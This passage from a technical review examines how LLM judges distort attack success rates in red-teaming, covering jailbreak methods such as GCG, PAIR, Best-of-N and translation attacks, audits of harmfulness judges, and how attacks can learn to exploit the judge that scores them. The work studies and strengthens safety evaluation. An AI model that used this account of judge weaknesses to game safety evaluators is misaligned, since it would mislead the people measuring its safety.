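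**Rewritten answers.** The defence by Gong and colleagues has to check rewrites of answers that a model gives during an attack. Their 100 test rewrites are similar, but another model wrote them, and the original answers came from an existing dataset. The published percentages imply that the annotators considered 75 of the rewrites equivalent to the originals. The entailment judge accepted 54 of those and 6 of the other 25, so it was right in 73 cases. Accepting every rewrite would have been right in 75. An embedding judge with a cosine cut-off of 0.8 was right in 71, so this test gives little reason to prefer entailment.

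The precision of 90% depends on most of the rewrites having kept their meaning. If only 10% had, as in *Adversarial GLUE*, a judge with the same error rates would have a precision of 25%. The defence lets the rewriter try again when the judge rejects a rewrite. If every attempt changed the meaning and the judge's mistakes were independent, at least one of five attempts would pass about 75% of the time.

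The annotators also judged whether both texts gave the same amount of "actionable information", which is a narrower question than whether they meant the same thing. In one example that the entailment judge accepted, the original answer describes how some people illegally share copyrighted material, and the rewrite tells the reader to do it. Both texts mention the same methods, so an annotator could reasonably answer yes, even though a description and an instruction differ in meaning.

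**Paraphrased responses.** Pinneri and Louizos used one small model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both to write the paraphrases and to judge them. They tested the judge on a public set of sentence pairs, not chatbot responses, that people had rated for similarity from 0 to 5. They counted pairs rated at least 4 as having the same meaning, though a rating of 4 still allows small differences. The paper's main text reports a precision of over 90% on high-similarity pairs. With the cut-off of 4, the judge reaches that precision only if it rejects every pair on which it is less than 98% confident, and it then finds just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs.

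Some of the paper's example paraphrases are doubtful. One changes "Don't let anyone in" to "Prevent any unauthorized access", which still lets authorized people in, and a guard model's safety score rises from 0.21 to 0.90. Such paraphrases can affect the results because the study counts a response as unstable if even one of its paraphrases changes the verdict. But the general finding doesn't depend on the judge alone, because Pinneri and Louizos also found that safety scores varied widely in two sets of 15–18 paraphrases that people had written and checked. Some refusals that differed only in wording got scores more than 0.9 apart for the same prompt.

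**Altered prompts.** Tran compared the judge's verdicts with edit distance instead of human labels. Edit distance measures only how much a text changed, so it can't show whether a verdict is right. The judge marked one pair as the same even though "What is the capital of France" had become a question beginning "Why did the capital of France", which can hardly have the same answer. The 313 test pairs all came from six short texts, such as "The quick brown fox", while the software is meant for more varied benchmark questions. The check did help Tran find and correct two faults in the software.

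### A red-team test with radiologists

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (Paschali, Aali and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models that summarize the impression, a radiology report's concluding section, for patients. The researchers had both reference reports and radiologists. They deliberately changed the report's meaning, rather than trying to preserve it, and checked whether the summary changed too. For example, if they changed "mild" to "severe", a good summary should describe a severe problem.

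A program made the changes using a dictionary of 247 medical terms with 985 replacements. It had collected the terms from real reports and proposed replacements that were related but not synonymous, and a radiologist then checked them. "Substantial" could become "small", and "embolus" (a clot that blocks a blood vessel) could become "atelectasis". The program changed measurements separately, for example from 1.5 cm to 3.3 mm. Because it recorded every replacement, Paschali and colleagues did not need a language model to identify what had changed.

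The researchers altered each of 300 CT and MRI reports in five ways. Three versions had one, up to four, or up to 16 replacements. The other two usually left out one, or up to three, of the points with the most medical terms. Each of the six models summarized the original and altered reports with both of two prompts, which gave 300 × 5 × 6 × 2 = 18,000 pairs of summaries.

The main judge, GPT-5, first listed each finding with its location, severity and certainty. It then decided whether the summary of the altered report kept the unaltered facts, reflected the edits (not at all, partly or fully), kept the right level of certainty, and added anything unsupported. The instructions define the failing score for certainty as "increased certainty", so they give no score for a summary that makes a firm diagnosis sound doubtful.

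GPT-5-mini wrote the most faithful summaries, as judged by GPT-5. When terms in the report were replaced, its summaries kept the unaltered facts in 85–86% of cases, depending on the prompt. They fully reflected the replacements in 39–40% of cases and partly in another 42–43%. When whole points were missing from the report, 87–90% of its summaries fully reflected the change. Summaries were more likely to reflect at least one replacement when the report had up to 16 than when it had only one, but less likely to reflect them all.

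### What does a "missed edit" measure?

Paschali and colleagues also calculated how often each kind of replacement went missing. For GPT-5-mini, the rate was 23.7% for anatomy, 22.3% for words expressing certainty, 21.2% for descriptors such as "substantial", and 8.1% for diseases. The word "suspicious" went missing in 52% of 46 cases. These rates combine mistakes by the summarizer with mistakes by the judge, so they don't measure exactly what patients would not have learned from the summaries.

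To get the rates, GPT-5 listed the differences it saw between the two summaries. A program then searched this list for the known replacements, allowing for variants such as plurals, and counted any it didn't find as missed. An edit could therefore be missing for three reasons:

- The summarizer left it out.
- The summarizer included it, but GPT-5 did not list it.
- GPT-5 listed it in different words, so the program did not recognize it.

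The third problem is likely to occur in summaries for patients, which are supposed to replace medical terms. If a summary used "slight" and "serious" for "mild" and "severe", GPT-5 might list the change using the new words, and a search for the original terms would fail.

Let *d* be the share of edits that the summarizer dropped, and *f* the share of the remaining edits that GPT-5 or the program failed to record. Then:

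*reported miss rate = d + (1 − d) × f*

If *f* were 10%, the reported 23.7% for anatomy would mean the summarizer had dropped only about 15%. The study doesn't measure *f*, which may also differ between categories. If summaries reword descriptors more often than the names of diseases, part of the gap between 21.2% and 8.1% comes from the measurement. GPT-5 could also make the opposite mistake and list a change that the summary doesn't contain, because it is also given the findings from the altered report. The formula doesn't account for this.

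Some of the omissions are real. In one case, the program changed mildly enlarged lymph nodes to markedly enlarged ones, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's summary mentioned only "enlarged lymph nodes near your right lung". To estimate the true rates, someone would have to read a sample of the summaries reported as misses and a sample of the rest.

### How closely did the judge agree with the radiologists?

Two radiologists in training answered the same four questions about 105 of the summaries. Paschali and colleagues measured agreement with the macro-F1 score. The F1 score for each possible answer is twice the number of cases in which both raters gave that answer, divided by the total number of times the two raters gave it. Macro-F1 is the average of these scores, so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. GPT-5 scored 0.55 with one radiologist and 0.56 with the other, while the two radiologists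 scored 0.53 with each other. Paschali and colleagues conclude that the judge agrees with experts about as well as experts agree with each other.

Two people can get a macro-F1 well above zero by guessing. Suppose they answer a yes-or-no question without reading the summary, and each says yes in a share *p* of cases. They should both say yes in *p*² of the cases, so the F1 for "yes" is 2*p*² ÷ 2*p* = *p*. The F1 for "no" is 1 − *p*, so the average is 0.5 whatever *p* is. The average is lower if one person says yes more often than the other. With three possible answers, the highest value to expect from guessing is one third. The last column of the table gives these chance values.

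| Question | GPT-5 and radiologist A | GPT-5 and radiologist B | Radiologists A and B | Most to expect from unrelated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are the unaltered facts right? | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Does the summary reflect the edits? | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Is the certainty right? | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Did the summary add anything unsupported? | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
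| Average | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 |

GPT-5 and the radiologists clearly agreed on only one question, whether the summary reflected the edits, and for that question the radiologists had a list of the altered terms. On the other three questions, most scores are so close to 0.5 that they may reflect little more than chance, since each has a standard deviation of about 0.05. The radiologists may also have differed in how readily they objected, which would lower the score even if they noticed the same problems. Either way, the radiologists hardly agreed with each other, so matching them is a low standard.

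Raters could disagree about whether some unsupported additions are errors. At least two of the three raters (GPT-5 and the two radiologists) found additions in 66 of the 105 summaries. Of the 100 additions in these summaries, 45 were recommendations for follow-up that the report did not contain, and two were invented diseases. One radiologist may consider a suggestion to see a doctor a fabrication, while another may see it as ordinary politeness.

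GPT-5 may also have missed many of the additions. The 66 cases are 63% of the 105 sampled summaries, all of which GPT-5-mini wrote using the shorter prompt. GPT-5-mini summarized 1,500 altered reports with that prompt, and GPT-5 reported additions in only 25% of those summaries. Either the 105 summaries were unusually bad, or the radiologists often agreed on additions that GPT-5 did not flag. In the second case, the study's published hallucination rates would be too low.

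The sample tests the judge on the right kind of text, but for only one of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. A second judge, MedGemma, rated the others differently. It ranked its own summaries as the most faithful and put those of Qwen 3, a small general model, in the top three. GPT-5 had rated fewer than half of Qwen 3's summaries as faithful when terms were replaced. This change in Qwen 3's position doesn't fit Paschali and colleagues' description of the two judges' rankings as consistent. GPT-5 is the more credible judge, since MedGemma's overall agreement with the radiologists was only 0.51 and 0.39.

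### What carries over from radiology?

Judging meaning is harder in most red-teaming studies than it was for Paschali and colleagues, because those studies lack reference texts and qualified experts. The texts are also less ordinary. Radiology benchmarks mainly contain reports that doctors or models wrote in the usual way, or edited versions of them, while an attack selects texts for the unusual behaviour they produce. Sharma and colleagues measured the perplexity of their altered questions, which is how unlikely the wording was according to a language model. It ranged from 16 to more than 13,000 depending on the attack, the target model and the dataset. A judge's accuracy on normal sentences is weak evidence of its accuracy on questions at the upper end of that range.

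Several findings from radiology recur in red-teaming studies. Human agreement is again only a modest standard for testing judges, and the choice of language model again changes the results. Simple baselines are also hard to beat. Counting words did about as well as some radiology metrics on ReXVal, and accepting every rewrite would have beaten the entailment judge in the test by Gong and colleagues. The closest parallel is metric gaming, because the word-swapping attacks found many texts that scored well on cosine similarity but had a different meaning.

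Other findings remain untested on red-teaming texts. In studies of radiology reports and scientific claims, researchers measured how judges responded to particular kinds of edit, such as a changed side of the body or a missing hedge. The validation figures from Sharma and colleagues and Gong and colleagues combine all kinds of edit, so a judge could handle negation well but overlook added conditions without changing the totals much. Researchers also have little evidence about repeatability. Corbière and colleagues scored the same radiology reports four times, but Paschali and colleagues ran each query once, at a setting that lets GPT-5's answers vary.

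Newer language models may make fewer mistakes than the judges in these studies, several of which were small or inexpensive models even at the time. But testers will still have to decide whether a description and an instruction with the same content are equivalent, or whether advice to see a doctor counts as an invention.

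## How do judge errors distort a reported attack success rate?

A judge distorts an attack success rate by missing successful attacks and by counting failed attacks as successful. When most attacks fail, the judge has many more chances to make the second error, so false alarms can make up most of the reported rate even if the judge is right about most answers.

Chouldechova and colleagues derive the relation between the true rate and the reported one. Let *p* be the share of cases in which the model really failed, *q* the share that the judge flags as failures, and TPR and FPR the judge's true and false positive rates:

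*q = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)*

The reported attack success rate includes both the real failures that the judge catches and the non-failures that it flags. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 prompts, or 5%, and the judge has a true positive rate of 0.95 and a false positive rate of 0.15. On average, the judge flags 47.5 of the 50 failures and 142.5 of the 950 non-failures. The reported rate is 190/1,000, or 19%, and three quarters of the flagged cases are not failures.

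The distortion changes with the true rate, even though the judge stays the same:

| True rate | Reported rate | Share of flagged cases that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 5% | 19% | 75% |
| 20% | 31% | 39% |
| 50% | 55% | 14% |
| 90% | 87% | 2% |

At a true rate of 75%, this judge's misses and false alarms cancel out. Above that, it reports too few failures.

### Working back to the true rate

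Solving the formula for *p* gives:

*p = (q − FPR) ÷ (TPR − FPR)*

In the example, (0.19 − 0.15) ÷ (0.95 − 0.15) recovers the true rate of 0.05. Statisticians call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

Correcting for judge errors can also raise a reported rate. *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?* (2026) tested jailbreaks, which are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, on a model that accepts audio. The judge's labels gave a success rate of 76.7%. Compared with a human's labels on 120 of the answers, the judge missed 13 of 99 successes and counted 2 of 21 failures as successes. The corrected rate is about 87% (approximate range 83–95%).

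*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same formula to a judge that decided whether two comments from reviews of a scientific paper were similar in meaning. On human-labelled pairs, the judge correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly labelled 3 of the 94 others as similar. When the judge labels less than 3.2% of the pairs in a set as similar, the formula gives a negative number, which the researchers replaced with zero. They note that the correction assumes the same error rates for all 65,704 pairs in the study.

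Small samples of human labels leave a judge's error rates very uncertain. If the FPR of 15% in the first example came from 100 labelled non-failures, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 8% to 22%. A reported rate of 19% would then be consistent with any true rate from zero to about 13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) proposes reporting a confidence interval with the corrected rate.

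The formula also magnifies errors when TPR and FPR are close. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate shifts the corrected rate by 1.25 points when the difference between TPR and FPR is 0.80, and by 10 points when the difference is 0.10. If TPR and FPR are equal, the judge flags failures and non-failures equally often, and no correction can recover the true rate.

A reported rate of zero can also be misleading. If a judge flags none of 100 answers, it could still flag up to about 3% of similar answers. If it also catches only a fifth of real failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 15%. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examined a judge of AI agents that handle transactions, argues that a reader who has only the judge's 0% can't set any upper limit on the true rate. That is correct, because the reader also needs to know what share of real failures the judge catches,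 and measuring that requires human labels.

### Repeated attempts multiply false alarms

Many studies try each harmful request several times and count it as a success if the judge flags any of the answers. If *f* is the false positive rate for one answer, and the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in *K* tries is:

*1 − (1 − f)^K*

If a judge has a 2% false positive rate and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false positive in 20 tries is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or 33%. A model that never failed would therefore have a reported attack success rate of 33%. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a judge with a 1% false positive rate wrongly flags about 39.5% of requests when each is tried 50 times.

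A judge's mistakes are rarely independent, because repeating a request tends to produce similar answers. If all the mistakes fell on the same 2% of requests, the false alarm rate would stay at 2% however many times each request was repeated. The true rate for a given study probably lies between 2% and the rate expected if mistakes were independent, and testers can find it only by checking the judge's final verdict on each request as a whole.

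More tries also expose more real failures. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2, an older open model, 100 times each without changing the wording. The measured success rate was 100% with a judge that looked only for refusal phrases, 80% with a trained classifier, and 50% with a language model that rated how specific and convincing the answers were. One of the researchers read the answers and, without formal criteria, estimated the rate at about 42%. By that estimate, repetition did break the model on many requests, but more than half of the successes counted by the refusal-phrase judge were false.

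An evaluation can also ask the judge about the same answer several times. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a jailbreak only if the judge rules the answer harmful on every call. This reduces false alarms caused by randomness in the judge. If the judge flags a borderline answer 30% of the time, five independent calls will all flag it only 0.2% of the time. But a consistent verdict can still be wrong, so the paper goes too far when it treats an answer flagged on every call as genuinely harmful. The rule can also miss real jailbreaks. If a judge catches 95% of them on each call and its misses are random, only 77% will be flagged on all five calls.

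### Changed questions that pass the input check

When a meaning judge checks rewordings, a positive verdict means that the rewording is fair, so its precision is the more useful figure. Suppose it accepts 100 rewordings with a precision of 90%, the figure from Gong and colleagues' check of their entailment judge. Ten of the 100 have then changed the question's meaning. A good model answers those ten differently, as it should, and the testers count all ten as failures. If the model really fails on 5% of the other 90, that adds 4.5 failures:

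*reported failures = 10 + 0.05 × 90 = 14.5*

The reported attack success rate is 14.5%, but the true rate is 5%. Only 10% of the accepted rewordings were bad, yet about 69% of the reported failures are false.

Searching for successful attacks makes this distortion worse. If tries are independent, an attacker who tries five accepted rewordings of each question and keeps any that changes the answer will appear to succeed on 54% of questions, but will have found a real failure on only 21%.

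The mistake also lowers the reported rate of models that miss changes of meaning. Suppose a second model changes its answer to only two of the ten questions whose meaning changed. It also fails on 10% of the fair rewordings, twice as often as the first model. Its reported rate is (2 + 9)/100, or 11%, so it looks more robust than the first model, whose rate is 14.5%.

### The audit in *A Coin Flip for Safety*

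*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a preprint from March 2026, compared four harmfulness judges with 6,642 human labels. Its researchers took 100 requests from HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, and attacked four open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They used five methods:

- **Direct prompting** sends the request unchanged, in this case many times.
- **GCG** adds a string of tokens to the request and alters it step by step to make an agreeable answer more likely.
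- **GCG-REINFORCE** does the same but also uses a judge's verdicts to guide the search.
- **PAIR** has a second language model rewrite the request repeatedly.
- **Best-of-N** makes random changes to the characters in the request, up to 10,000 times, and keeps the answer that a judge considers most likely to be harmful.

A fifth judge, a trained version of StrongREJECT, first screened all the answers, and people labelled only those it flagged. They scored each answer from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and scores of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts.

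The researchers compared the four judges on 2,746 answers, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Guessing would therefore be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the judges' average accuracy as 57% in one passage and 53% in another. Accuracy also depended on which model had answered. With direct prompting, HarmBench's own judge correctly classified 45% of the answers from Llama 3.1 8B and 58% of those from the 27-billion-parameter Gemma.

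A different cut-off would not have helped much. For the Llama answers, JailJudge, another of the four judges, gave a randomly chosen harmful answer a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the attack. Scoring at random would give 50%.

Best-of-N gained the most from false positives. In the paper's main example, it had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after the researchers corrected for false positives. It makes thousands of tries, and the judge can wrongly count any of them as a success. GCG-REINFORCE can learn to produce what its judge scores highly, as some radiology models did in training. The labelled answers did not become consistently more harmful as the attacks progressed, but the screening had already removed most refusals from the early steps, which makes any increase in harmfulness harder to see.

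The judges also agreed with each other while being wrong. The researchers measured agreement with a score based on entropy, where *h* is the share of judges that call an answer harmful:

*agreement = 1 + h × log₂ h + (1 − h) × log₂ (1 − h)*

The agreement score is 1 if all four judges agree, 0 if they split two against two, and about 0.19 if they split three against one. For several of the 100 requests, the average score was close to 1, yet the judges' verdicts regularly contradicted the human labels. In another test, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17% on answers that the other three judges had all got wrong. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, it would have stayed at about 54%. A majority vote among such judges would therefore repeat many of their mistakes.

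### How far do these results reach?

The near-chance accuracy applies to a difficult set of answers, because every harmless answer in the test had already misled StrongREJECT and judges tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 900 obvious refusals out of 1,000 answers and guesses on the other 100, half of which are harmful. Its overall accuracy is 95%, but only half of the answers it flags are harmful. The second figure is more useful for interpreting an attack success rate.

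*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) reports much better results on answers that no judge had screened in this way. On 400 answers that included refusals, HarmBench's judge agreed with human labels 88.3% of the time, and a prompt-based version of StrongREJECT agreed 89.5% of the time. On another 330 answers with the refusals removed, StrongREJECT reached 93.0%. Removing refusals therefore doesn't by itself reduce judges to chance-level accuracy. The prior screening, the choice of attacks and the labelling rules could each explain part of the gap.

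*A Coin Flip for Safety* also can't show how many harmful answers StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the answers it passed. The paper is strong evidence that some attack success rates contain many false alarms, but it doesn't show how much the missed harmful answers would offset them.

Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, did label both successful and failed attempts. They work at FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests how well leading models' safeguards handle requests about weapons and cyberattacks. Their judge counted an attempt as a success only if its automated scores for compliance, relevance and harmful content were all high enough. On 600 labelled answers, it wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. Its main fault was therefore the opposite of the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*,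 and a judge this strict can make a model look safer than it is.

The human labels also depend on how harm is defined. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, labellers scored whether the model complied, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful. If the labels had required correct instructions, fewer answers would have counted as harmful and there would have been even more false alarms.

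The paper's totals also contain an error, because either the counts or the percentages are swapped. It lists 1,437 harmful answers as 78% of the data and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The percentages are probably swapped, because the paper also states that the number of answers falls as the harm score rises. If so, only about one in five of the answers that StrongREJECT flagged were judged harmful by people. If the counts are swapped instead, nearly four in five were.

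### Does multiplying by precision fix the rate?

*A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects each success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision. When the precision comes from the same cases as the rate, this gives:

*q × precision = TPR × p*

The correction removes the false alarms but doesn't add the failures the judge missed. In the first example, it gives 19% × 0.25 = 4.75%, close to the true 5% because the judge misses few failures. For a judge that misses 23.6% of failures, like FAR.AI's, the result would be almost a quarter too low.

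It can even make an estimate worse. In Mu's set of 330 answers, people counted 73 successful jailbreaks, or 22.1%. The published scores of one judge from the JailbreakBench benchmark imply that it flagged 85 answers, including 55 of the 73 successes, and missed the other 18.

| Rate | Jailbreaks on text (330 answers) | Jailbreaks on audio (120 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts | 25.8% | 73.3% |
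| Judge's verdicts × precision | 16.7% | 71.7% |
| Human labels | 22.1% | 82.5% |

In both cases, the uncorrected rate is closer to the human rate than the corrected rate is. False alarms and misses partly offset each other, and the correction removes only the false alarms.

As with Gong and colleagues' judge, precision changes with the mix of cases, so testers can't reuse a value measured on one mix for another. In the first example, precision is 25% when the true success rate is 5% and 86% when the true rate is 50%. When the true rate is 50%, a tester who multiplied the reported 55% by the 25% precision would get 14%. The inverse formula would give the correct 50%, because it uses TPR and FPR, which don't automatically change with the success rate.

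When testers try each request repeatedly, they also need to distinguish the chance that a flagged answer is harmful from the chance that a request produces at least one harmful answer. Suppose 22% of flagged answers are harmful, and the judge has flagged five answers to the same request. If the flags are independent, the chance that at least one is harmful is 1 − 0.78⁵, or 71%. Multiplying the reported success rate by 22% would greatly understate the attack's success. The paper also calculates the chance for each request, and recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first.

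### When do errors cancel in a comparison?

Testers often care less about the exact rate than about which of two systems is safer. If the judge has the same TPR and FPR for both systems, A and B, subtracting one reported rate from the other gives:

*q_A − q_B = (TPR − FPR) × (p_A − p_B)*

The order of the systems is then correct for any judge whose TPR exceeds its FPR, apart from chance variation, but the gap between their rates shrinks. With the judge from the first example, true rates of 5% and 10% become 19% and 23%. The second system fails twice as often as the first, but its reported rate is only about a fifth higher.

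*A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) relies on a stronger version of this argument. It counts a jailbreak only if at least four of five judges from different model families call the answer harmful. It argues that because the same five judges score every model, their errors shift every rate in the same direction and leave the gaps between models intact. But the gaps shrink even when the judges' error rates are the same for every model, and those rates may differ because the models write different kinds of answers. The models ranked in the same order under every voting rule, from one vote to all five. This makes the order more credible, but the check wouldn't reveal a mistake that all five judges make about one model.

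Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can be equally accurate on two systems and still make equal attack success rates look different. In their example, both systems fail in 50% of cases and the judge is right about 80% of each system's answers, yet the reported rates are 46% and 60%. These figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 for the first system, and 0.90 and 0.30 for the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges ranked the same models differently. One gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while the other gave 64% and 36%.

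A judge's error rate can also differ between attacks. Nguyen and colleagues tested an attack that translates requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, then translates the answers back. Among eight attacks, it had the highest success rate according to the refusal-phrase judge (96.0%) and the lowest according to the language-model judge (2.7%). They read the final answers selected for one model and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request into English, which the refusal-phrase judge counts as a success. Measuring that judge's false positive rate on other attacks would not reveal this problem.

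Correcting both systems' scores with the same error rates can make the comparison between them less accurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared how many biology exam questions two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered correctly. A positive verdict there means a correct answer rather than a successful attack, but the arithmetic is the same.

| Method, with Mistral Large as the judge | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points |
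|---|---|
| Answer key | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 |
| Same correction for both models | −33.0 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 (95% interval −63.5 to +52.8) |

TPR minus FPR was 0.38 for Qwen's answers but 0.09 for Gemma's. The shared correction divided the raw gap by 0.38, giving about −33, which enlarged a gap that already had the wrong sign. Separate corrections removed most of the bias, but the judge assessed Gemma's answers so poorly that the resulting interval was too wide to be useful.

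Unequal errors don't always overturn a result. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared jailbreaks that use images under four conditions, and a human labelled 250 of the answers. Switching from the judge's labels to the human's would raise the success rate by 7.2 points in one condition and lower it by 3.4 in another. The order of the conditions stayed the same, but a gap of less than about 10 points between those two could have disappeared or reversed. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) found with both kinds of label that models that shared a pretraining run were vulnerable to more similar sets of prompts than models that shared only their training data. The difference in correlation was 0.203 with the judge's labels and 0.156 with human labels on the same answers.

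A single pair of error rates may not accurately describe even one judge, because its errors can vary by subject. The judge used for FAR.AI's leaderboard missed 33% of the successful jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity, and its false positive rate was 7.6% for chemistry and below 3% elsewhere. Timm and colleagues also measured these rates partly on older models than those they ranked. For example, they labelled answers from Grok 4.3, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, while the July 2026 ranking covers Grok 4.5, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

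The misses matter because the leaderboard calls a jailbreak "universal" only if the judge counts it as successful on at least 75% of the requests in a field. If the judge always missed a third of the successes in biology, a jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67%, below the threshold. Ten biology jailbreaks passed the threshold on Grok 4.3, so the judge probably catches more than two thirds of the answers that the strongest jailbreaks produce. None passed on Grok 4.5, which could mean better safeguards, but ruling out a higher miss rate on the new model would require human labels on its biology answers.

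## What should a judge pass before its scores count as a safety measurement?

A judge's scores can support a safety claim only if testers have checked the judge on the kinds of text, model and attack that the claim covers. The table lists the checks in order, with the failure each one guards against.

| Step | Failure it guards against |
|---|---|
| 1. Write down which changes of meaning count before seeing any results | Testers accept or reject a rewording according to whether it produced a failure |
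| 2. Have at least two qualified people label cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and report how well they agree | The judge copies one person's habits, or people defer to the judge |
| 3. Draw the cases from the attacks and models under test, including cases the judge passed | Error rates from easier texts don't apply, and nobody notices the judge's misses |
| 4. Test harmless and meaning-changing edits separately | A judge that flags nearly everything, or nearly nothing, looks accurate |
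| 5. Compare the judge with word count and other surface measures | The judge gets credit for a pattern that a simple program could find |
| 6. Keep a second judge or a human audit out of the search and the training | The attack or the model learns to exploit the judge |
| 7. Correct the rate with human labels and give an interval | False alarms and misses distort the headline figure |
| 8. Fix and publish the judge's version, prompt and settings | A change of judge looks like a change in safety |

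Official guidance supports several of these steps but mostly concerns tests of what models can do. The most detailed document is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. It advises evaluators to define in advance what they want to measure, compare the judge with human judgements on a representative sample, and keep the judge's logs. It does not set a minimum accuracy or sample size, and it does not cover red-teaming.

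Other bodies are still drafting guidance or give voluntary advice. In early 2026, the US standards agency, NIST, asked for comments on a draft guide to automated benchmarks, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. In the same month, Singapore's media and technology regulator, IMDA, published voluntary guidelines, the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability*. Red-teamers therefore have to choose and defend their own pass marks.

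A capable model isn't necessarily a reliable judge. In a test of AI agents that the UK AI Security Institute describes on its website, two automated judges disagreed with human annotators in about 23% and 28% of cases. In most languages, the judges were more lenient than people because they missed nuances and inconsistencies.

### Why high agreement can mean little

Raw agreement is misleading when nearly all cases have the same label. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept their own ratio of verdicts:

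*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)*

In *AdversaBench*, Khandelwal (2026) attacked a small model with altered prompts and had three language models judge whether each answer broke a written specification. Pairs of judges agreed on 80–87% of answers, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were between −0.05 and −0.11. The paper reports 45 prompts, but its percentages fit only the 30 in its pilot run.

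On those 30 answers, one judge found 29 failures and another found 27. Two judges voting at random in these proportions would agree 87.3% of the time. These two judges agreed on 26, or 86.7%, so kappa is (0.867 − 0.873) ÷ (1 − 0.873), or −0.05.

This doesn't prove that the judges were bad. One judge passed a single answer, and the second passed three others. If the single answer had been among the three, kappa would have been 0.47. A statistic that depends so heavily on one answer can't show whether the judges recognise a success. Testers need a sample with enough of both failures and non-failures, and they should report agreement on each kind separately. If they choose to include more of the rarer kind, they have to correct for this when they estimate the overall rate.

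A judge's kappa should also be compared with the kappa between human raters. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, found that on one set of answer pairs people agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.92, while the best judge reached 0.75. On a set of technical answers, the best judge reached 0.62 and people only 0.56. The judge with 0.75 had more room for improvement despite its higher kappa, because it fell short of human agreement.

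### Can testers measure reliability without human labels?

Some statistics from educational testing can be calculated from the judge's verdicts alone, but *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that they mostly describe the test set. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against a list of ten points, and built the answers so that the right verdict on every point was known. The judge returned usable verdicts for 180 of them.

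KR-20, a common statistic, measures how consistently the points on a checklist rank the answers. It was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked barely more reliable. When Zhu ran a simulation that kept the judge's error rate at 4.7% and varied only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was far more informative. The judge credited answers with 10.4% of the points they lacked but overlooked 0.1% of the points they contained. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. A team testing a meaning judge could report errors in the same way for each category of change, such as quantity, negation or scope. If most misses involve added conditions, the team knows which part of the prompt to rewrite.

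Testers can measure a judge's reliability without labels by rewording its instructions and counting how many verdicts change, but this test doesn't measure validity.

### Testing each kind of mistake

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) provides software that carries out much of step 4. The software rewrites texts in several ways, lets a person accept or correct each rewrite, and then gives the results to the judge. Dev and colleagues tried it on four language models acting as harmfulness judges. The table shows how often, on average, the four judges gave the expected verdict on two public sets of harmful requests.

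| What the judge received | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|
| An answer rewritten so that the verdict should flip | 63% | 50% |
| A paraphrase | 72% | 58% |
| The same words in a different layout (three versions) | 50–62% | 73–83% |
| A longer version with the same content | 77% | 65% |
| The same text several times | 68% | 83% |

Dev and colleagues call the judges robust on these two sets, which is hard to reconcile with 50% accuracy on the rewrites that should have flipped the verdict. The figures are also very rough, because each test used only about 10–15 texts. Five correct verdicts out of ten are compatible with a true accuracy from 24% to 76%.

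The last row helps interpret the others. On HarmBench, the judges matched the expected verdict slightly more often on paraphrases than on repeated, unaltered texts, so the 28% mismatch rate on paraphrases may reflect ordinary errors unrelated to rewording. To measure invariance, testers should compare the verdict on each edited text with both the verdict on its original and the human label.

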